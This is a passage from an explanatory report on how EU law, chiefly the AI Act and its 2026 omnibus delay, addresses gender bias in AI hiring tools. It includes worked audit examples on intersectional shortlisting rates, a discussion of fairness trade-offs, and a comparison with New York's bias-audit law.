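In paragraph 22 of the 2020 opinion, the employment committee notes "a need for a critical mass of data to train algorithms" and welcomes the Commission's plan for a common European data space. More data, however, would not necessarily represent women better or contain less old prejudice.

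The Commission went further in recital 44 of its draft AI Act, which called for data that are relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. None of Gálvez's nineteen amendments concerns that recital. Kumpula-Natri tabled amendment 211 to it on behalf of the S&D group, which wanted developers to reduce possible biases in data sets and to pay "specific attention to women, vulnerable groups and children". Gálvez belonged to the group and had no obvious reason to object, but she did not sign the amendment. Its wording is the kind of list she criticised two years later.

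Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative who later became the Commission's vice-president for technology, proposed weakening the same recital by deleting the words "representative and free of errors" (212). Deleting "free of errors" is easy to defend, because no large data set is entirely free of them. But "representative" is the word that would rule out a data set with too few women in it.

Gálvez came closer to asking for bias audits in an amendment she tabled with six co-signatories eight months before the release of ChatGPT. It covered general-purpose AI systems that customers might put to high-risk uses (215). Unless developers forbade such uses, they would have had to give deployers, the organisations that use a system, enough information to test its performance and data. An employer who screens CVs with a language model, for example, could use that information to check whether the model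 scores women and men differently. The amendment would not have required employers to do so, and the signatories did not mention sex as something to test for.

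## Did EU law adopt these remedies, and would they reduce bias?

The AI Act includes versions of several remedies that Gálvez supported, such as bias checks on data, notice to applicants and access for public authorities. It does not give a rejected applicant the right to have a person reconsider the decision, and its duties for hiring tools will not apply until December 2027. Her influence is impossible to isolate, because the Commission, national governments and many other members of the Parliament wanted similar rules.

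### From the 2020 resolution to the AI Act

The employment committee's opinion first contributed to the resolution that the full Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020. The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) summarises what members wanted in a future regulation, including safeguards and remedies against bias and discrimination, a right to redress, and gender equality.

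The resolution could only request legislation, because the Commission alone can propose most EU laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later, but it had already published its own plans for AI legislation in February 2020. So the similarities do not show that the resolution led to the Act, much less that one committee's opinion did.

The resolution and the Act differ most on certification, which the resolution would have given to national authorities. Under the Act, a hiring tool can go on sale without a public body's approval once its supplier has checked it against the requirements and signed a declaration that it complies.

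The final AI Act includes some of what Gálvez and her co-signatories asked for in 2022. They wanted gender equality among the rights that matter when deciding whether a system is high-risk, and recital 48 lists it. They also wanted compulsory codes of conduct for all AI systems, but the Act keeps these codes voluntary. Article 95 suggests that the codes cover effects on gender equality and the diversity of development teams, so the Act encourages but does not require the wider range of developers that the employment committee called for.

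### What the Act requires of suppliers and employers

Article 10 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to examine their training and testing data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. This wording is softer than the Commission's draft, but it keeps the requirement for representative data that Virkkunen had tried to delete.

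Article 13 requires suppliers to tell buyers how well a system performs for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". Lawmakers did not set a numerical limit for bias or require separate tests for women and men.

Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Employers must also tell applicants when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them, so having a recruiter briefly check the ranking does not remove the duty. Unions do not get the access to documentation that Gálvez and her colleagues sought, although member states may adopt laws that protect workers better.

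The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the person overseeing a system must be able to override its results. But the Act leaves out the right of review that the employment committee proposed, so an applicant cannot make that person reconsider her case.

Article 27 requires an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before its first use, but it does not apply to most private employers. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the possible harms, and what they will do if those harms occur. A town council that uses software to screen applicants for a library job would have to do this, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software on far more people would not. The chain may still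 need a data protection assessment under the GDPR.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is closer to what the civil liberties committee requested in 2020 than to the employment committee's right of review.

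The Act came closer to meeting the employment committee's demand for official access to training data. Under Article 74, the authorities that enforce the Act can obtain the documentation and data sets of high-risk systems. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can ask those authorities for documents and, if the documents are not enough, for a technical test of the system. An equality body could therefore get something close to a bias audit.

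### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them through the "digital omnibus" on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is intended to simplify the AI Act. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to recruitment and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as many medical devices.

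Articles 10, 26 and 27 are postponed, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so an employer could argue that the right does not yet cover any system.

The main official reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards telling suppliers in detail how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

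The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a supplier puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to it until its design changes significantly. Until then, the supplier can keep selling the same model to new customers. Public authorities must make the systems they use comply by August 2030, but private employers have no deadline. Before the final vote, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some sensitive systems could stay outside the rules permanently. Frequent updates make this less likely for hiring software, although suppliers may dispute whether retraining a tool on newer CVs changes its design. The directive on equal treatment applies to both old and new tools.

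The European Parliament passed the omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Gálvez does not appear to have taken a public position on the delay. Her S&D group voted 114 to 4 in favour, with 11 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), but the group's vote is poor evidence of her own view.

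The same law bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Suppliers of general image generators must take reasonable measures to prevent this. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, a year before the rules on hiring tools.

### What an audit by sex alone misses

Suppose a company uses software to shortlist candidates from 1,000 applicants, half of them women. An auditor counts how many women and how many men reach the shortlist.

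| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All women | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Women from the ethnic majority | 400 | 56 | 14% |
| Women from ethnic minorities | 100 | 4 | 4% |

The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.6. Many auditors would compare this ratio with 0.8, a threshold from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. The threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve a closer look. Even in the United States, falling above or below it does not settle whether discrimination occurred.

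EU law has no such threshold for indirect discrimination. In Seymour-Smith (1999), the Court of Justice held that a smaller gap could also count as evidence if it persisted over a long period. In the example, the auditor would next check whether the men and women were similarly qualified for the job.

An audit by sex alone would show that women are shortlisted less often than men, but not that minority women are affected most. Women from the majority reach the shortlist at 0.7 times the men's rate, and women from minorities at 0.2 times. The company could then appear to solve the problem by shortlisting 20 more women, all from the majority. The rate for all women would rise to 16 per cent and the ratio to 0.8, but minority women would still have a 4 per cent chance.

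The auditor needs the same breakdown for men, because the total of 100 shortlisted men doesn't show how minority men fared. If minority men also have a 4 per cent chance, the software may be treating ethnic minorities of both sexes badly. If they have a 20 per cent chance, like other men, the disadvantage falls specifically on minority women.

With a tenth as many applicants, a shortlist without minority women could easily occur by chance. If each of the ten minority women had the same 14 per cent probability of being shortlisted as other women, there would still be a 22 per cent probability that none of them was.

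To do the breakdown, the company must know its applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, but not sex, as especially sensitive. The omnibus made the fuller audit easier by adding Article 4a, which lets employers as well as suppliers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. Its strict conditions include a ban on giving other parties access to the data, which could make it difficult to use an outside auditor. The article does not require anyone to do an audit.

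### Balanced data and competing ideas of fairness

A supplier that finds such a gap might try to correct it with more balanced training data. This helps when the original data included too few women for the software to score them reliably, but it does not correct bias in the decisions recorded in the data.

If a supplier trains hiring software on 5,000 applications from men and 5,000 from women, but past managers hired 20 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of equally good women, the software will still learn that women succeed less often. The supplier could also adjust the data so that equal shares of men and women count as successful. Even then, career breaks could act as a proxy for sex, and someone would have to decide whether a break matters for the job.

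Even without biased records, a tool that is fair by one measure can be unfair by another. Suppose that 100 of the 500 men and 60 of the 500 women really are suitable, perhaps because fewer women had access to the right training. The software shortlists 100 men and 60 women, as before, including 80 of the suitable men and 48 of the suitable women. In both groups, it finds 80 per cent of the suitable candidates, and 80 per cent of those it shortlists are suitable. But it shortlists 20 per cent of all the men and only 12 per cent of all the women.

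The tool treats women and men alike by these two measures, but the ratio of shortlisting rates is still 0.6. It also shortlists 20 of 400 unsuitable men (5 per cent) but only 12 of 440 unsuitable women (2.7 per cent). Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that if the share of suitable people differs between two groups, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all three of the accuracy of its shortlist, the share of suitable people it misses and the share of unsuitable people it lets through.

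Regulators therefore have to choose which kind of equality matters most, and Article 10 does not specify one. The law also limits how employers can pursue equal numbers. In Kalanke (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave priority to equally qualified women in grades where women were under-represented. Adding points to every woman's score would be legally risky for the same reason. Removing a criterion that the job does not require is safer and deals with the cause of the imbalance.

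### New York's experience with compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual, independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers that use these tools must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, so an audit would reveal the low rate for minority women in the example. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer that publishes poor results may keep using the tool unless doing so breaks other laws against discrimination.

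Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is ignoring the law or has no such tool.

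Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

New York's record is thus mainly evidence about enforcement, and does not show whether audits reduce bias when employers carry them out. The AI Act makes it harder for companies to exempt themselves, because a recruitment tool that profiles applicants always counts as high-risk. But the Act does not require suppliers or employers to publish an audit, so applicants and researchers may see even less than they do in New York.

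### The cost to smaller companies

Critics of the Act object that compliance is expensive and that small companies have fewer sales to spread the cost over. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only postponed the problem. The EU acknowledges in the omnibus that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities made the burden "heavier than expected".

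Estimates of the cost of compliance depend on what they include. In 2021 the Commission expected the requirements to add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. But a study for the Commission that year, by Andrea Renda and colleagues, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large software company probably has one already, while a start-up with ten employees may not.

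The objection is therefore serious for small suppliers but less convincing for small employers, most of which would buy a hiring tool from someone else. The supplier has to examine the data and prepare the documentation once, and can share the cost among its customers. The employer's own duties are lighter, and most private employers do not have to do the fundamental-rights assessment. The omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized suppliers use a simplified quality management system, which was previously open only to the smallest.

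EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, offers another reply in its statement *AI Omnibus deal*. It argues that the Commission should have helped companies with guidance, resources and timely standards, but instead used "simplification" to weaken safeguards before they had begun to apply. Guidance and standards would reduce the cost, though not eliminate it, and would keep the protection in place.

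Undetected bias also costs rejected applicants earnings, and an employer of any size can lose a discrimination case for using a biased tool. If an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Records from a bias audit would help it do so, or let it see that the tool needs changing before anyone sues.

### Women's health and the EU's equality strategy

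The Parliament returned to AI bias in a resolution on health inequalities, which it adopted on 16 September 2026. Members warned that AI in healthcare can reinforce gender bias, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara pide reducir la brecha de género en la investigación* (2026). They blamed inequalities in women's care partly on decades of medical research designed around male anatomy, as Italian Network's *DONNE* (2026) reports. A diagnostic tool trained on that research could miss a disease whose symptoms differ in women.

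The resolution passed by 390 votes to 218, with 29 abstentions, and is not binding. From August 2028, Article 10 of the AI Act will require data to be checked for bias for many AI systems in medical devices.

The European Parliament's *Gender health gap* (2026) announced that FEMM had approved the draft in June by 27 votes to 9. Gálvez chaired the committee at the time. The rapporteur was Billy Kelleher, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, and committee members proposed 516 amendments to his draft. The warning about AI fits Gálvez's earlier criticism of biased clinical trials, but chairing the committee does not show that she suggested it.

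Her connection with the Commission's gender equality strategy for 2026–2030 is looser still. The European Parliament's *Gender Equality Strategy 2025* (2025) records that Parliament voted in November 2025, by 310 to 222 with 68 abstentions, to ask for an ambitious strategy with measurable goals. Gálvez chaired FEMM at the time, but the strategy is the Commission's document.

In the previous strategy, for 2020–2025, the Commission warned that algorithms could repeat or amplify gender biases that programmers might be unaware of, and promised research on the problem through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The Commission can use such strategies to commit itself to proposing laws or spending money, but not to require an employer to test a hiring tool.
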